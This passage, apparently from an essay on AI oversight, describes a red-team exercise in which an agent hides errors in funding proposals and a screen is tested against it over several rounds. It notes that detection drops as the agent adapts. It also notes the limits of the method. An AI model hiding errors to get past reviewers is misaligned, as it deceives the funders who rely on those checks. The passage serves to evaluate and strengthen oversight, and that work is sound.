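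Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that comes closer to these conditions, in which one team has an agent hide errors and another team looks for them. The first team can record where each error is, so the answer is known even if no expert finds it. A funder could let the agent see which errors the screen caught and try again for several rounds. If the screen catches 90% of the errors at first and 40% after five rounds, 40% is the better estimate of how it will perform against a model trained to win its approval.

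This test is also limited because an agent told to hide an error may hide it differently from a model that has merely learned what reviewers like, and the agent can't deliberately plant an error it doesn't recognise as one. The result also depends on which agent hid the error, so the funder would have to repeat the test whenever a more capable model started writing proposals.
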